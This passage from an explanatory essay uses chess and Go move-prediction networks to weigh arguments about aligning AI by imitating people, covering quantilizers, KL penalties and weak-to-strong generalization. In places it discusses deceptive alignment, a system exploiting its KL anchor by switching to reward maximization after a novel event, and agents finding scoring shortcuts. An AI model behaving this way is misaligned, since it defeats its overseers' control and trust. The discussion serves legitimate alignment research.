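Two findings make this less worrying. First, the improvement was widespread, as 91% of the 105 players became easier to predict. Second, Carlson repeated the experiment in Go with professional tournament games, using KataGo's human-trained network for the predictions and a KataGo search for the evaluations. The search evidence reduced the loss by 2.2% for games from 2025 and by 1.8% for games from 2014 and 2015, when no Go program was good enough to help a professional cheat. The effect is much smaller than in chess, but the Go models learned from far fewer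 positions.

For strong Go amateurs, the effect of adding search was about zero. But their positions were searched much less thoroughly, with about two thirds of the candidate moves left unevaluated, so the result may not support the idea that only the best players calculate deeply. Carlson warns against treating it as proof that search doesn't help for strong amateurs.

### Planning, or a network that is too small

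A single pass through a network may be poor at copying the planning in strong play. The network does the same amount of arithmetic for every position, while a strong player spends a second on a forced recapture and several minutes on a twelve-move combination. This would explain why search helps most with strong players, in slow games, and in positions where the natural-looking move fails.

The rival reading is that the networks were just not good enough. Monroe and colleagues argue that earlier work used search to shore up weak models of people. Without any search, Maia-3 predicts human moves better than Allie does with adaptive search, and its lead over earlier searchless networks is largest for the strongest players. Carlson's tests on rapid games show what size alone can do:

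| Players' rating | Maia-3, 23 million parameters | Maia-3, 79 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 900–1200 | 51.9% | 52.1% |
| 1500–1800 | 54.6% | 55.1% |
| 2100–2300 | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| 2500–2800 | 58.8% | 61.2% |
| Above 2800 | 56.8% | 58.0% |

A larger network, like search, helps most with strong players, so this pattern in the gains from search doesn't show which of the two readings is right. It also means that a larger network without search would have achieved part of Matilda's gains. Above 2800, the larger Maia-3 gains 1.2 points over the medium one, and Matilda gains 2.4 on its own mixture of blitz and rapid games, so a larger network might provide half the gain that search does. Above 3000, Matilda gains six or seven points, and size would have to add much more than it does in this table to account for the same share.

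Maia-3 also trained on few games at that level. Players above 2600 were together given the same quota of games as a single 100-point band lower down, and the model responds erratically to its rating input in that range. In one middlegame position that Carlson tried, the probability of the top move fell from 65% to 27% as the rating rose to 3200, for no apparent reason. Carlson answers that the version without Stockfish's evaluations trained on plenty of extra games by strong players and hardly improved. But that version was a small network attached to a frozen Maia-3, so it could only reorder Maia-3's suggestions. Retraining the whole network on grandmasters' games might have done much better.

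The two readings may be compatible. Monroe and colleagues cite work by Jenner and others that found signs of learned look-ahead inside a Leela network, which suggests that a large enough network can do some of the planning in one pass.

The case for adding search is stronger for playing strength than for prediction. None of these papers tested Maia-3 against experts, and accurate prediction doesn't guarantee strong play, since Allie lost to experts when it played without search. A direct test would add the same search to all three sizes of Maia-3 and measure both prediction accuracy and results against strong players. If search helped because the network was too weak, its benefit should shrink as the network grows.

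## Arguments over aligning AI by imitating people

A copy of a person might share the person's abilities, errors or values, and arguments for and against imitation-based alignment mix these together. Games provide good evidence about abilities, which ratings measure, and errors, which engines can grade, but almost none about values. A player who gives up a pawn in the opening may have miscalculated, or may have done it deliberately because they enjoy wild positions. Stockfish's evaluation drops by the same amount either way, and a network can predict the move perfectly without representing the reason for it. An honest master and a cheat using an engine can also play the same winning move, so the move alone doesn't show whether the player is trustworthy.

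### A copy that stays within human limits

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, base their argument on human ability and human values. They note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who gained it would accept human extinction. An AI that did both would be a terrible imitation of any person, and training pushes an imitator towards good imitation. Cohen and Hutter apply this argument only to systems trained purely to imitate. They consider AI trained to plan over the long term for reward a serious danger.

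Engines trained to imitate people can play better than those people, which contradicts a strict version of the claim about ability. ChessFormer 1000 became stronger than the best players in its training data, and maia1 beats the players it copies. But both improved by avoiding mistakes that vary from player to player, and both remained far weaker than the best human players. A copy of 1100-rated players that plays like a careful 1500-rated player is still within the human range, which is the limit that matters for Cohen and Hutter's argument.

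*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives a formal version. Earlier guarantees for imitation assume that the task restarts, which undoes the effects of any mistake. The paper drops this assumption and lets the imitator ask the person it imitates for help.

Their imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the person, each with a weight. Whenever the person makes a choice, the candidates that predicted it well gain weight. The imitator then takes seriously only a top set of candidates. A candidate belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the heavier ones, where α is a small number chosen in advance. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any candidate in the top set gives it. Here is how that works for three candidates and three chess moves, of which C loses a piece:

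| | Move A | Move B | Move C | Ask the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
| Candidate 2 | 50% | 45% | 5% | |
| Candidate 3 | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Imitator | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |

The lowest probabilities add up to 80%, so the imitator hands the move to the person one time in five. It never plays C on its own, because one credible candidate assigns it zero probability.

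If the top set includes the true model of the person, the imitator can't choose any given move by itself more often than the person would. Including the moves it asks the person to make, each move is at most (1 + θ) times as likely as it would be if the person were playing, where θ is the probability of asking. If θ never exceeds 1% in a 40-move game, any particular sequence of moves is at most 1.01^40, or about 1.5, times as likely.

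Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight, and that the imitator asks for help less often over time. In their toy example, the imitator stands in for a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. Over 32,768 time steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times, on roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

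Their final theorem bounds the probability of a bad event without assuming anything about how often the imitator queries the person. The bound with the imitator in charge falls towards zero as the event becomes less likely with the person in charge, but it is extremely loose. In a 40-move game with 30 legal moves per turn, a starting weight of one half for the true model, and α at 0.05, the bound drops below 1, and so becomes informative, only for events that had less than one chance in 10^1,236 with the person playing. It therefore doesn't limit ordinary blunders, but it does rule out anything the person would never do, since the bound for such events is zero.

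The theorems also require the true model to be on the list of candidates. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this is often infeasible, and the condition seems to fail for the chess engines. Without search, Allie played far worse than 2500-rated players even with its rating input set to their level, so perhaps no setting of its weights would reproduce their play. Allie also had no human demonstrator to consult, as the imitator in the theorems does.

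### When the copy can't do what the person does

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees the appeal of an AI that "never does anything you wouldn't do," as Arbital's *Against mimicry* puts it. But he objects that imitation doesn't ensure this when the copy lacks one of the person's skills.

His example is a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person stacks them in about three seconds 95% of the time, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot can knock the blocks over just as the person does, but needs ten seconds to stack them. The person wants it to stack them slowly, but by several natural measures its best imitation is to fail every time. The divergence of its behaviour from the person's is then ln(1/0.05), or about 3. If it ever stacks the blocks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the person never does that.

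A chess network can output any legal move, so it isn't limited in quite the way the robot is. But it may lack the calculation a person uses to decide when to play a move. Suppose a piece sacrifice works in 30 of 100 similar-looking positions and loses in the other 70. A master can tell them apart and sacrifices only in the 30 where it works. A network that can't tell them apart minimizes its training loss by giving the sacrifice a 30% probability in every position. If its moves are sampled from those probabilities, it will sacrifice about 30 times on average, as often as the master, but about 21 of those sacrifices will lose.

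Allie's opponents saw something like this when it gave away pieces in apparent sacrifices with no follow-up. The Go networks that lost ladders had a similar weakness. Maia9's low rating suggests that the weakness is common. It also gets worse as the imitated players get better, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to copy the most capable people.

Christiano answers some objections to imitation. If the person is bad at the task, the person can work with an AI assistant, and the new system can be trained to copy the pair. A predictor can also use any tool that helps, and a planning algorithm may help it predict what plan a person will follow. In chess, Stockfish's evaluations did help Matilda predict the strongest players better. For the rest of the problem, he falls back on maximization, such as training the robot to earn a high score from someone who rates how well it reproduces the intended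 behaviour. A rater could give slow stacking full marks. But the system is then maximizing a score again, which brings some problems he would like to avoid.

### Predicting an error without making it

The opposite worry is that a predictor could become more capable than the people it predicts. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that the internet probably contains lists of numbers followed by their two prime factors. A person can write such a list by multiplying primes, but a language model that predicts the factors from the product has to factor it, which is much harder. A model that predicts people's mistakes also may not be prone to them itself, just as an actress who knows you well enough to guess your errors may reproduce them on stage without being error-prone.

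A chess network that imitates players of every level resembles this actress. Allie, with faithful sampling and its rating input matched to its opponents, performed about a thousand rating points better against experts than against beginners, using the same weights. Judging its ability from its games against beginners would badly underestimate it. Karvonen's networks also had more skill than they showed in some games. A copy's mistakes are therefore weak evidence that it can't do better, and a safety plan that relies on the copy being as limited as it looks would be unreliable.

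This doesn't show that the network recognizes errors as errors. It could learn that weak players take a certain pawn and strong players don't, without learning that taking it is a mistake.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that it draws conclusions about the trained system from the demands of the training task. Predicting all human text perfectly would take more than human ability, but no real model predicts perfectly, and the best possible loss is a poor guide to what a given network will achieve. Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was making the narrower point that training keeps rewarding improvement after the system reaches human level. He confirmed roughly this reading.

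The narrower point holds in chess. Larger versions of Maia-3 were better at predicting strong players, and a superhuman engine's evaluations helped predict the moves of players rated above 3000. But training to predict people rewards only the abilities that help to predict them. The superhuman version of KataGo, a Go engine, predicts human moves poorly, for example. Without search, no engine trained only on human moves came close to the best human players, whatever abilities the training would have rewarded in principle.

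Some supposedly human data comes from a better source than an unaided person. Yudkowsky mentions text that people spent hours revising and reports of experimental results that nobody could have predicted. If Carlson didn't filter out bots and suspected cheats, a network trained on the highest-rated Lichess games would largely learn to predict engines, and its limits would partly be Stockfish's rather than those of human players.

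### Whether a copy would learn to plan too well

David Krueger raises a related concern in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* Human decisions come from planning, so a system that imitates them well probably plans too. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the argument, optimal planning is simpler than planning with all of a person's quirks. A learner biased toward simple explanations might therefore learn to plan optimally, which could involve seizing resources to ensure success.

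Cohen and Hutter reply that a system clever enough to take over the world should also be able to tell human plans from optimal ones. The training data contains many examples of the difference. Evidence from chess supports them, because the networks learned the blunders of 1100-rated players even though "play the winning move" is a much shorter description than any that covers those blunders. Maia uses the network design that AlphaZero used to learn far stronger play, so the networks weren't simply too small to learn anything better. A weaker version of Krueger's worry remains, because the data may not show how people would differ from a perfect planner in rare situations.

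Yudkowsky has also argued that if a system can simulate a person reasoning towards a goal, the ability to reason that way exists somewhere inside it. Cohen and Hutter answer that a plan worked out inside a system has no effect unless something carries it out. Allie illustrates both points. Its value output estimates who will win, which could help it choose moves, but without search Allie doesn't use the estimate that way. Allie performed far better against experts once the researchers added adaptive search, a fairly standard piece of software that uses the estimate to choose moves.

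The argument that most worries many alignment researchers is that a trained system might contain a planner with goals of its own. The planner would imitate people during training so that the training doesn't alter it, then pursue those goals once the system is in use. Hubinger and others described this possibility, called deceptive alignment, in 2019. Cohen and Hutter give two replies. First, the planner would need to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth and will still exist after training, and learning to predict people gives it little reason to form that belief. Second, during training the planner only approves the output of the part of the network that imitates people. Constant approval contributes nothing, so training should gradually remove the planner. They admit that this second reply depends on how the network is built and isn't conclusive.

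Human-move predictors can't settle the matter, because a network with such a planner would score just as well on held-out games as one without it.

### Asking for better than human

A model that predicts people can also be used to produce the work of an unusually good person. Users of the chess engines can enter a high rating, and a language-model user might supply the first page of a brilliant research paper and let the model continue. In probability theory, this is called conditioning. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) observe in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that asking for better work always means conditioning on something less likely, which adds risk. Even a correct prediction may be unsafe, because the output depends on who or what would have produced such work.

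A mild request does little harm but also little good. In the position where people choose A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, those moves lead to winning chances of 55%, 50% and 20%. If the predictor has learned these figures and the user asks how people play in games they go on to win, the new probabilities are the old ones multiplied by each move's winning chance and rescaled, which gives 66%, 30% and 4%. Move C becomes much rarer, but the average chance of winning rises only from 50% to 52%.

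Suppose the user asks for the next move of a player who has just won 20 games in a row against strong opposition. Say that one account in 1,000 secretly uses an engine and wins 99% of its games, while an honest player at this level wins 60%. An honest player wins 20 in a row about once in 27,000 attempts, and an account using an engine does so 82% of the time. The odds are about 22 to 1 that this player is using an engine. A good predictor would therefore predict engine moves, even though the user wanted the moves of an exceptional human.

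In chess that is a nuisance, but with a text predictor the machine might be an AI that nobody should trust. Hubinger and colleagues don't think this rules the method out. If the predictor considers it fairly unlikely that a dangerous superintelligent AI already exists, conditioning on a good outcome can still be much better than hoping for one.

In chess and Go, asking a network for stronger play can also have too little effect. Raising the setting of Maddison and colleagues' Go network from 1 dan to 9 dan added only a small fraction of the real difference in strength between players of those ranks, and Maia-3 responds erratically to very high rating settings. Cohen and Hutter rely on a similar limit when they discuss a language model continuing a story about an AI conquering the world. They argue that the model would write what a human author would write, and human authors don't know how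 to conquer the world.

### Quantilizers

If people's actions are safe but not good enough, a system could choose among the better ones. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to do this, called a quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, a quantilizer ranks the actions a person might take by how useful they seem, then picks at random from the top fraction, q, choosing each action in proportion to how often people take it.

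Write D(a) for the probability that a person takes action a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer does. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and scales up the rest by 1/q, so, as Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, sets it out,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

for every action. Let c(a) be the harm an action does, which is never below zero. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

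expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm of the person)/q

With q at 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times the human level, however badly the programmers chose their measure of usefulness.

Suppose a chess engine's value network rates one rare sacrifice as winning when it actually loses the game. The other moves are all sound.

| Move | People | Estimated chance of winning | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Always the best estimate | Top-choice play |
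|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing sacrifice | 0.1% | 90% (wrong) | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| Strong move | 4.9% | 70% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| Solid move | 35% | 60% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Usual move | 60% | 55% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The top 10% consists of the sacrifice, the strong move and a 5% slice of the solid move. Multiplying each share by ten gives the quantilizer's probabilities. People lose by playing the sacrifice once in 1,000 times, the quantilizer does so once in 100, and an engine that always plays the move it rates highest does so every time.

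Top-choice play happens to be safe in this position, but it has no such bound. It always takes the most popular action, which raises that action's probability from D(a) to 100% and multiplies the harm by 1/D(a). Nobody sets D(a) in advance. If the usual move were the losing one, the harm would increase by a factor of only 1.67, but if the most popular of many options had a 2% share, the factor would be 50. On any one chess turn, the factor can't exceed the number of legal moves. Whole plans and long texts have no such ceiling, since people may produce even the most likely one only once in a billion times. Carey makes the same point about any method that picks a single action from a continuous range, including methods that maximize a weighted mixture of reward and human likeness.

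The KL penalty in the anchored search described earlier limits an average over actions, whereas a quantilizer limits each action separately. With q at 0.1, a quantilizer's KL divergence from people is at most ln 10, or about 2.3. A system limited only by that divergence could spend 20% of its choices on an action that people take once in a million times. The quantilizer would take that action at most once in 100,000 times.

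#### Where the bound runs out

MIRI reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and chess shows why. If the engine quantilizes every move with q at 0.1, a particular sequence of 40 moves can be up to 10^40 times as likely as in human play, so the bound for the whole game is too loose to be useful. To keep the factor for the game at ten, q would have to be about 0.94 on each move. The engine could then exclude only the worst-looking 6% of human play each time, which would remove some blunders but not raise it to champion level.

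The bound also assumes that hidden effects can be harmful but not hugely beneficial. Suppose the 10% of people's actions that look most useful each do nine units of unnoticed harm, and the other 90% each do one unit of unnoticed good. People do no net harm on average, but a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% does nine units of harm every time. Both amounts could be a million times larger and people would still average zero, so the quantilizer's harm has no limit. Only pure imitation has a guarantee in this unlimited case, which *When to use quantilization* considers a fair description of fully general, autonomous tasks.

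Carey tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and video games in which the stated reward left out part of what the designer wanted. In the pinball game, for example, an agent can score forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Judged by what the designer wanted, the quantilizers beat agents trained purely on the stated reward in all three. Compared with plain imitation, the strictest quantilizer was clearly better at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers were somewhat worse at the other two tasks. One of those was pinball, the only task of the three that the theorem covers. The theorem describes a perfect quantilizer, and Carey's networks only approximated one.

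For chess, a rough quantilizer would be easy to build. *Explained simply* gives a recipe: sample many actions from a model of people, rank them, and choose at random from the top. Allie could supply the moves, and its value output could rank them. But the quantilizer's bound would then be relative to Allie's move probabilities, not people's. If people make some absurd move once in 10,000 times and Allie wrongly gives it a 1% probability, a quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% (q = 0.1) could play it 10% of the time, a thousand times the human rate.

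### Training an imitator for reward

Developers of language models take a less cautious approach. They train a predictor on human text, then train it further for reward, with a penalty for departing from the original predictor. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty can fail because the original predictor is only a model of people.

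People might never take a certain action, but the predictor might still give it a 1% probability because its data don't rule it out. A system that also takes the action 1% of the time has zero divergence from the predictor but infinite divergence from the people. A careful predictor has to give some probability to such actions in situations unlike any in its data, because the data don't show what people would do there.

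Their main theorem shows how a system could exploit this. It concerns an idealized predictor that uses every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of human behaviour and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. One such program describes people who act normally until some new event occurs and maximize the reward from then on. If it is 20 bits longer than the ordinary explanation, it has about a millionth of the weight. The system can wait for the event and then switch to maximizing reward, which adds 20 × ln 2, or about 14, to the divergence. Nearly all of that increase comes from the first few such actions. After them, the predictor assigns a high probability to more of the same, so continuing adds almost nothing.

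More data barely helps. The simplest event that has never happened becomes more complex as data accumulates, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Real predictors are very different from the ideal one in the proof, though a small experiment with a language model showed a related effect.

Chess networks could show a mild version of this. Karvonen's networks estimate a player's skill from earlier moves, so a few strong moves early in a game should make the networks predict strong moves later with higher probability. A search penalized for diverging from such a network might therefore incur a large penalty for its first few inhuman moves and smaller ones after that. Researchers could check this by measuring the divergence at each move.

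With the right settings, the anchored searches in chess and Go made play both stronger and more human. That is encouraging about ability, but it provides little evidence about the danger that worries Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, which arises when a reward leaves out something important and a very high score is itself a bad sign. In chess the reward is correct, because a win is what everyone wanted, however strange the moves that led to it.

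Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary predictor with the cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. As long as the true model of the person is among the imitator's top-ranked models, it never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. A system kept close to the imitator is therefore at least as close to the person, and an action the person would never take has zero probability. However, the system sometimes has to stop and ask, and its abilities may not go far beyond human ones. Nobody has a practical way to compute this imitator. An ensemble of several networks might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks might all overlook the same possibility.

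### What imitation does not copy

Reward and search are tempting because imitation alone may miss something people rely on. In *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes argues that it misses the way people keep learning over weeks, months and years. Engineers could add a program that collects new data and retrains the network, but the learning would then come from that program, not from imitation. He means this narrowly and warns against concluding that language models are stupid or can't lead to superintelligence.

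Engines trained to imitate human players don't learn from the games they play. A bot with fixed replies can lose to the same winning line every day, whereas a person would lose that way two or three times and then try something else. Sampling moves at the rates people play them would vary the bot's play, but it still wouldn't learn from its defeats. KataGo's Human SL model can imitate professionals from different years, but a copy of the 2016 professionals wouldn't turn into the 2018 ones by playing for two more years, because playing doesn't change its weights.

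One response is that a better imitator could also copy the learning. A model that reads a player's last thousand games might predict how that player will have improved by the next game. Byrnes doubts that more context would be enough, because he thinks the true description of a person who is learning lies far outside the hypotheses a language model can represent. If he is right, the assumption behind Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's theorems fails for the people whose work would be most useful to copy, such as scientists who spend years on a new idea.

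Adding a separate learning process would solve the problem of ability, but the argument that imitation is safe wouldn't automatically apply to the resulting system. The system would start as a copy of people and then change in ways that depend on the new process. AlphaGo Master also started from human games, and it surpassed human level once it was trained to win.

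## Whether the findings hold for language models

Developers start training a language model much as they would train a human-move predictor. The network reads human-written text and learns to give a high probability to whatever came next. If the results from chess and Go apply to imitation in general, a language model trained on many writers should, at low temperature, avoid the errors that vary from writer to writer and repeat the ones that most writers share.

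### Learning from a weaker teacher

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied what a strong model learns from a weaker teacher that makes many mistakes. The teacher stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. All the models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and had been trained only to predict text before the experiment. The researchers trained a small model, the teacher, on correct answers and had it answer new questions. They then trained a larger model on those answers, mistakes included. They also trained the larger model on correct answers to measure how well it could do.

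Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 50%. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of zero.

| Task | PGR | With a larger student and the same teacher |
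|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles, first move only | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 40% when teacher and student are close in size | Falls |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer a person preferred | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Stays low |

In chess, some student models with a much weaker teacher did worse than the same models did without puzzle training. When each model instead taught one only somewhat larger than itself, the last student in the chain did better than one taught directly by the smallest model. This method helped little on the language questions and not at all on the preference task.

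The student models had already been trained on chess games in which both players were rated at least 1800, so they had much of the skill they needed and the puzzle labels only had to draw it out. ChessFormer 1000 learned only from weak players' games. Burns and colleagues therefore show that a model can outperform its latest teacher, but not that it can outperform everyone it has learned from.

#### How far the students copied mistakes

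The students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. Suppose a teacher is right on 70% of questions and its student agrees with it on 80%. Even if the student agrees with every correct answer, it must also repeat the teacher's mistakes on another 10% of questions, so it copies at least a third of the teacher's errors. On the preference task, students far larger than their teachers often improved at first, then got worse within the first pass through the training data as they began to fit the teacher's errors.

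Larger students copied fewer of the errors, though, and adding a training term that reinforced the student's own confident answers reduced copying further. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the term raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Burns and colleagues also built artificial teachers that were equally accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. When the teacher's errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When the student could easily reproduce the teacher's reasoning, it copied the errors and hardly improved. In the most extreme version, the researchers included the teacher's answer in the question, and PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%.

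This closely matches the difference between scattered and shared errors in chess. The averaging works differently, because one teacher answers each question once and the student has to average across similar questions. An error survives if something in the question predicts it. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) similarly summarises the existing theory as saying that students inherit the errors they can represent and may filter out the rest. Researchers still disagree about what filters out the errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists explanations based on the student's greater capacity, constraints during training and early stopping, while *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points to differences in what the teacher and student know.

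The result could be worse with human teachers. Language models have read a great deal of human writing, so they may find people's mistakes much easier to predict than a small neural network's. Burns and colleagues say this problem may inflate their results.

#### Later results

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, repeated the exercise with openly available models. Their measure of recovery uses the untrained student as its baseline instead of the teacher, so the PGR column below is calculated from their accuracies.

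| Task and student | Teacher | Student before training | Trained on teacher's answers | Trained on correct answers | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 54.5% | 38% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 39.9% | 95% |
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 83% |

PGR can be misleading. In the last row it is 83%, but the student was already far better than its teacher, and the teacher's answers added less than one percentage point. The second row is more surprising, because the student reached 38% although its teacher solved only 7% of the puzzles. This could happen if the teacher's wrong moves were scattered, like those of the erratic player in the chess theory. The student's earlier training may also have helped.

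Uzunoğlu and colleagues then trained a small network to predict, from the teacher's internal activations, whether each answer was right, and kept only the answers it rated most likely to be right. The Qwen student rose to 44.1%, higher than when it was trained on the puzzle set's own solutions. The filter favoured easier puzzles, but that doesn't explain this student's gain, because training on equally easy puzzles without the filter gave only 35.9%. About 95% of the answers that passed the filter were correct, so this student no longer had a bad teacher, and training the filter required puzzles with known solutions.

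Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine AI agents. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They could submit unlimited attempts for scoring, and in the maths and coding tests they found shortcuts that ignored the teacher. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. Large recoveries are clearly possible on small models, but it's too early to count on them elsewhere.

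### Combining what different people know

Abreu and colleagues tested three ways a model might outperform its sources: skill denoising (averaging out errors), skill selection (following whoever knows the subject) and skill generalization (combining facts known to different people). To control who knew what, they took a network of facts with the structure of Wikidata, a public database, and gave everything in it invented names. Simulated experts then wrote paragraphs of simple sentences about the facts, and some of the sentences were false. The researchers trained a language model on these paragraphs.

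In the denoising test, each of 100 experts had only 20% of the facts right and random errors for the rest. At low temperature the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly, while at temperature 1 it stayed near 20%. Low temperature acts as a vote among the experts, as in the chess theory, and random errors are the ideal condition for such a vote.

To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 subject areas and had experts write mostly about what they knew. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Abreu and colleagues present this as a remedy for misconceptions that nonexperts share. But each simulated expert's errors still seem to have been drawn separately, so a vote could also have removed many of them. A better test would give most of the nonexperts the same wrong answer.

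Combining knowledge is the case with no real counterpart in the chess theory. Suppose one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that founder was born. Neither can say where the company's founder was born, but a model that has learned both facts might produce the answer. On such questions, the model scored 34%, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. It scored over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step.

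This model gave correct answers that none of its sources could have given, whereas a top-choice copy can't play a move that none of the players would choose. This makes it less reassuring that chess copies stay within the human range. But the model's scores are modest, and each answer follows from two facts that people had already written down, so none is close to a discovery.

### Errors that many people share

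*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested for the opposite effect. It defined an imitative falsehood as a false answer that is likely under the model's training text, and used 817 questions written to provoke such answers. One question was what happens if you smash a mirror. A small version of GPT-3 answered with a harmless definition of a mirror, and the largest version answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

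The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, against 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in one family was 17% less truthful than one sixty times smaller, although larger models did better on similarly worded questions that involved no misconception. This suggests that the larger models had learned the misconceptions better, as expected from better imitation of human text. The models also answered at temperature zero, the setting at which popular errors are hardest to avoid.

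While writing the first half of the test, Lin and colleagues threw out questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. They also counted "no comment" as truthful, which helped models that gave little information. The 58% therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-3 was wrong in general. Chess data also records moves that players committed to, such as taking a poisoned pawn, whereas most people who write about broken mirrors bringing bad luck probably don't believe it. A text predictor can therefore pick up errors that people repeat more often than they make.

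More recent evidence suggests that larger models don't have to do worse. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, retested eleven other tasks on which larger models had done worse, and found that performance recovered on six of them with still larger models. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports the result stated in its title. TruthfulQA scores have become hard to interpret. *CHORD* (2026) still uses the benchmark to test for misconceptions, but *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports evidence of contamination, meaning that the questions may have been in the models' training data, so a high score could now come from memorization.

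Not all of a language model's falsehoods come from people. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model will produce false statements wherever its training doesn't allow it to tell them from facts, and that most tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. The chess and Go engines also made errors of this sort, such as sacrifices with no follow-up.

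### Acting like a weaker student

Maia learned to blunder like a weak player by training on weak players' games, whereas people usually just ask a language model to imitate someone less able. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) used reading tests taken by 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11. They told each model to answer as a typical fifth-grader would, and added that the pupil might not always be right. The last column measures how far the spread of scores is from that of the real pupils, who averaged 68.7%.

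| Who answered | Average accuracy | Distance from the real pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils in other classes | 66.1% | 0.006 |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 0.518 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8% | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.732 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 98.5% | 0.773 |

Random guessing produced a more realistic class of pupils than any of the models did, and the more capable models were less realistic. Balog and Bakken conclude that the models need built-in limits. Their own simulator can carry only a fixed number of statements from the text into the answering stage, and its results were significantly closer to those of the pupils.

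Top-choice play may explain some of this. If 70% of pupils answer a question correctly, a model that always gives the most common answer will never get it wrong. A prompt in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025) explicitly requires this approach, telling the model to answer correctly if the average student probably would and otherwise to give the most likely mistake. The sampling temperature explains much less. Balog and Bakken used 0.7, and at that setting an accurate predictor would be right about 75% of the time on a two-option question that 68.7% of pupils get right.

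Training models on real student work brings their writing closer to that of students. In *SWIM* (2026), a study of simulated student essays, prompted models wrote a median of 304 words, while students wrote 167, and the models imitated weak writers by adding superficial mistakes. A model trained on student essays wrote 158 words and reproduced much of the weak writers' sentence structure, but its prose was still too polished. So the failure of models to act like a child is mostly evidence about prompting. GPT-3.5, after all, predicted human chess moves better than Maia when it was just given a game to continue.

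A language model would need more than the right number of errors to simulate a student convincingly. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) argues that a simulated student with a misconception should give it up only when the teacher's feedback addresses that misconception. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026) calls for models that can lose one skill and keep the others. Chess predictors that sample each move from those of a whole rating group have much the same weakness, because their mistakes, taken together, don't resemble one player's.

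### Training that goes beyond imitation

The chatbots in these tests have been trained to do more than imitate human writing. After the first stage of training, developers usually collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict them. They then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scores highly, often with a KL penalty that keeps the language model close to its earlier version. For mathematics or code, the reward can come from checking the answer.

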